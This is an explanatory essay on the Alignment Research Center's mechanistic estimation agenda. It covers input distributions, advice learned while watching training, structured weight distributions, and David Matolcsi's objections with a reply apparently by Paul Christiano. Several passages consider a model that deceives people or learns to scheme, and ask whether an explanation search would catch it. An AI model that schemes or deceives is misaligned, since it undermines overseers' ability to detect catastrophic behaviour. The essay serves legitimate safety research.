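The activation function can also make Gaussian clusters non-Gaussian. If a neuron's input has mean 3 and standard deviation 1 within a cluster, its ReLU is on 99.9% of the time and leaves the Gaussian almost unchanged. If the mean is 0, half the outputs are zero. One could divide the inputs further by which neurons are on, as ARC did with its smallest AlgZoo networks. The network is then exactly linear within each region, but a Gaussian cut off at the region's edges is no longer Gaussian. Dividing the inputs therefore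 usually gives a simple function or a simple distribution within each region, but not both.

Learning clusters from data need not conflict with mechanistic estimation. The Alignment Research Center argues that an estimator may learn about its inputs from samples, because nature, unlike the trained model, hasn't been optimised to look good to us. Even then, it helps to use the samples to learn the input distribution rather than to run the model on them. Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with variance 1 and a true mean of 0, but we don't know the mean and want the probability that an input exceeds 3. We could count how many samples exceed 3. If we instead use the samples to estimate the mean, then calculate the probability from the Gaussian formula, the squared error is about 69 times smaller for any large number of samples. This advantage depends on the inputs being Gaussian.

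### Recording structure while training creates it

A basis that suits a network today may not suit it after further training. If a useful direction turned by a hundredth of a degree at each weight update, always the same way, then after 9,000 updates it would be perpendicular to where it started.

As of 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) plans to monitor training, detect structure as it enters the weights, and turn that structure into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would then calculate something like the probability of a catastrophic failure, and developers would train the model to reduce that probability.

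Choosing a good basis may require watching the network train, because finding structure in a finished network could be infeasible. Most cryptographers believe that one can rewrite any program so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from running it. If somebody did this to a network's weights, no method could reliably find good coordinates by searching the finished network. Ordinary training doesn't deliberately scramble networks this way, so the argument concerns the worst case, but ARC wants methods that would work even in that case.

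What would the advice look like? One suggestion, in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, is a structured distribution over weights. The Alignment Research Center would look for a distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly be a random draw, and then use methods designed for random networks. Here is a simple case. Suppose training has given each of a layer's 256 neurons a weight vector

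wᵢ = aᵢv + rᵢ,

where v is a direction of length 1 that all the neurons share, aᵢ is close to 1, and rᵢ is random as before, with entries of variance 2/256. For independent inputs of variance 1, the random parts contribute about ±0.125 to the covariance of two neurons. The shared part contributes aᵢaⱼ, or about 1. An estimator that took the weights for purely random would be badly surprised by covariances that large. The advice needed to correct it is v and the 256 values of aᵢ, which is 512 numbers in all. The estimator can then follow the activation's component along v carefully and treat the rest as random. At order 2 it could just compute the whole covariance matrix from the weights. At order 3 and above, where the full tables soon become too large, the advice indicates which part of them to calculate.

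ARC doesn't think the suggestion works quite as stated, and gives a counterexample. A network might begin by applying a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, to its own weights, and its later behavior might depend on the result. If someone tries about a million random sets of weights and keeps one for which the result begins with 20 zeros, the weights will still look random, and no simple distribution over them would capture the zeros. The advice would have to describe the result instead, so the useful structure may be in something the network computes along the way.

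The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more general idea that draws on the theory of data compression. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, can in principle be described very briefly by the rules of the games, the training algorithm and a random seed. But recovering the weights from that description means repeating the training. Longer descriptions might take less time to unpack, so perhaps good advice is a series of descriptions, each longer and faster to unpack than the last. ARC calls many of these thoughts half-baked and says that it doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial case. It adds that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

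### Does anyone have to choose what to explain?

The strongest doubts about this programme have come from David Matolcsi, who used to work on it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends his series of posts. He doubts that every surprising mathematical fact has a reasonably short explanation, and thinks that a formal language for such explanations would revolutionise mathematics. But he worries most about how a search for explanations should divide its effort.

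Suppose a language model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has never connected the two. An explanation of the model that derived both facts from gravity would be better by most standards. But a search that rewarded such discoveries could use all its compute on physics that the model itself doesn't use, and never reach the part of the model that deceives people. If the search may instead accept any regularity without explaining it, it could simply accept "the model behaves well when asked to". Matolcsi saw no good way to decide which regularities the search should have to explain. One proposal was to start from a program that detects catastrophes and work backwards to whatever in the model could trigger it, but he knew of no method for doing so.

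An SAE has the same difficulty with a rare but dangerous feature. Gradient descent allocates a model's capacity to whatever reduces the training loss, without anyone drawing up a list of priorities. A similar process for explanations could miss scheming, which might not reduce the loss but which an explanation would still have to cover.

In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, someone who is almost certainly Christiano wrote that ARC no longer needs to allocate capacity in this way. The writer mentions being back at ARC, and Christiano announced his return as its executive director in *Returning to ARC* (2026), a position he also lists on his website. The reply and the announcement both use the phrase "testing computational machinery" for the same distinction.

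The reply uses a family of estimators, one for each computing budget, instead of a single estimator. An explanation would describe only the structure that training has put into the network, and could be about as large as the network itself. It would leave all the unstructured detail to the estimator, which handles more of it as its budget grows.

Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits, only the first ten affect its output, and it returns 1 on 49% of the 1,024 combinations of those ten. The explanation should include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter. It should leave out the 49%, because a deviation of one percentage point is well within chance for 1,024 coin flips. Nobody has to decide in advance whether the 49% is important, because an estimator with enough compute finds it by checking every combination. If the estimator can check only 512 combinations, it presumes that the rest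 are split evenly, which gives a typical error of 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling 512 random inputs.

This answers part of the objection. If training taught a model to scheme, the scheming is structure that a complete explanation would have to include, however rarely it appeared. But completeness is a demanding requirement. According to the reply, a very specific question may still need extra advice of its own, and the allocation problem remains for facts about the outside world. For those facts, the plan is to model whatever is needed to predict the training loss, on the grounds that the model can't have learned more than that. Matolcsi no longer followed the work closely enough to respond in detail.

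According to *Returning to ARC*, the plan depends on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon itself, which for a network means not much harder than training it. He thinks the second is less than 50% likely, and he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

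A critic raised a more basic objection in response to ARC's 2024 overview of its research. Independence is a useful idea, the critic argued, but that doesn't mean the best explanations of networks will be built from it. The critic asked, for instance, which presumption of independence would account for the way an image model renders the random texture of a cat's fur, and wanted ARC to try its ideas on more questions like that before basing a large plan on them. ARC defended the search for mathematical explanations in general, but admitted that it had focused too much on one specific form of them.

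### Coordinates as part of the advice

If ARC's plan works, someone or something will still have to choose coordinates. The shared direction v in the structured weights is one axis of a basis, chosen because training made it important. A crosscoder's dictionary or a list of clusters could also serve as advice. Some advice doesn't concern the axes of any layer, such as the fact that two layers compute the same function h. A basis is also only part of the advice needed, because it doesn't determine which of the remaining correlations to track.

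Allowing an explanation to be as large as the network also makes room for a dictionary at every layer, but not for all the covariances between latents. Gemma-2-2B has about 2.6 billion parameters and 26 layers. Third-order tables for the coordinates of its residual stream would take about 53 billion numbers, 20 times the size of the model. Dictionaries of 16,384 latents for every layer would take just under a billion, which leaves room for about 1.6 billion more. But there are 3.5 billion covariances between latents in the same layer, so the advice would have to leave out more than half of them, even before counting covariances between layers.
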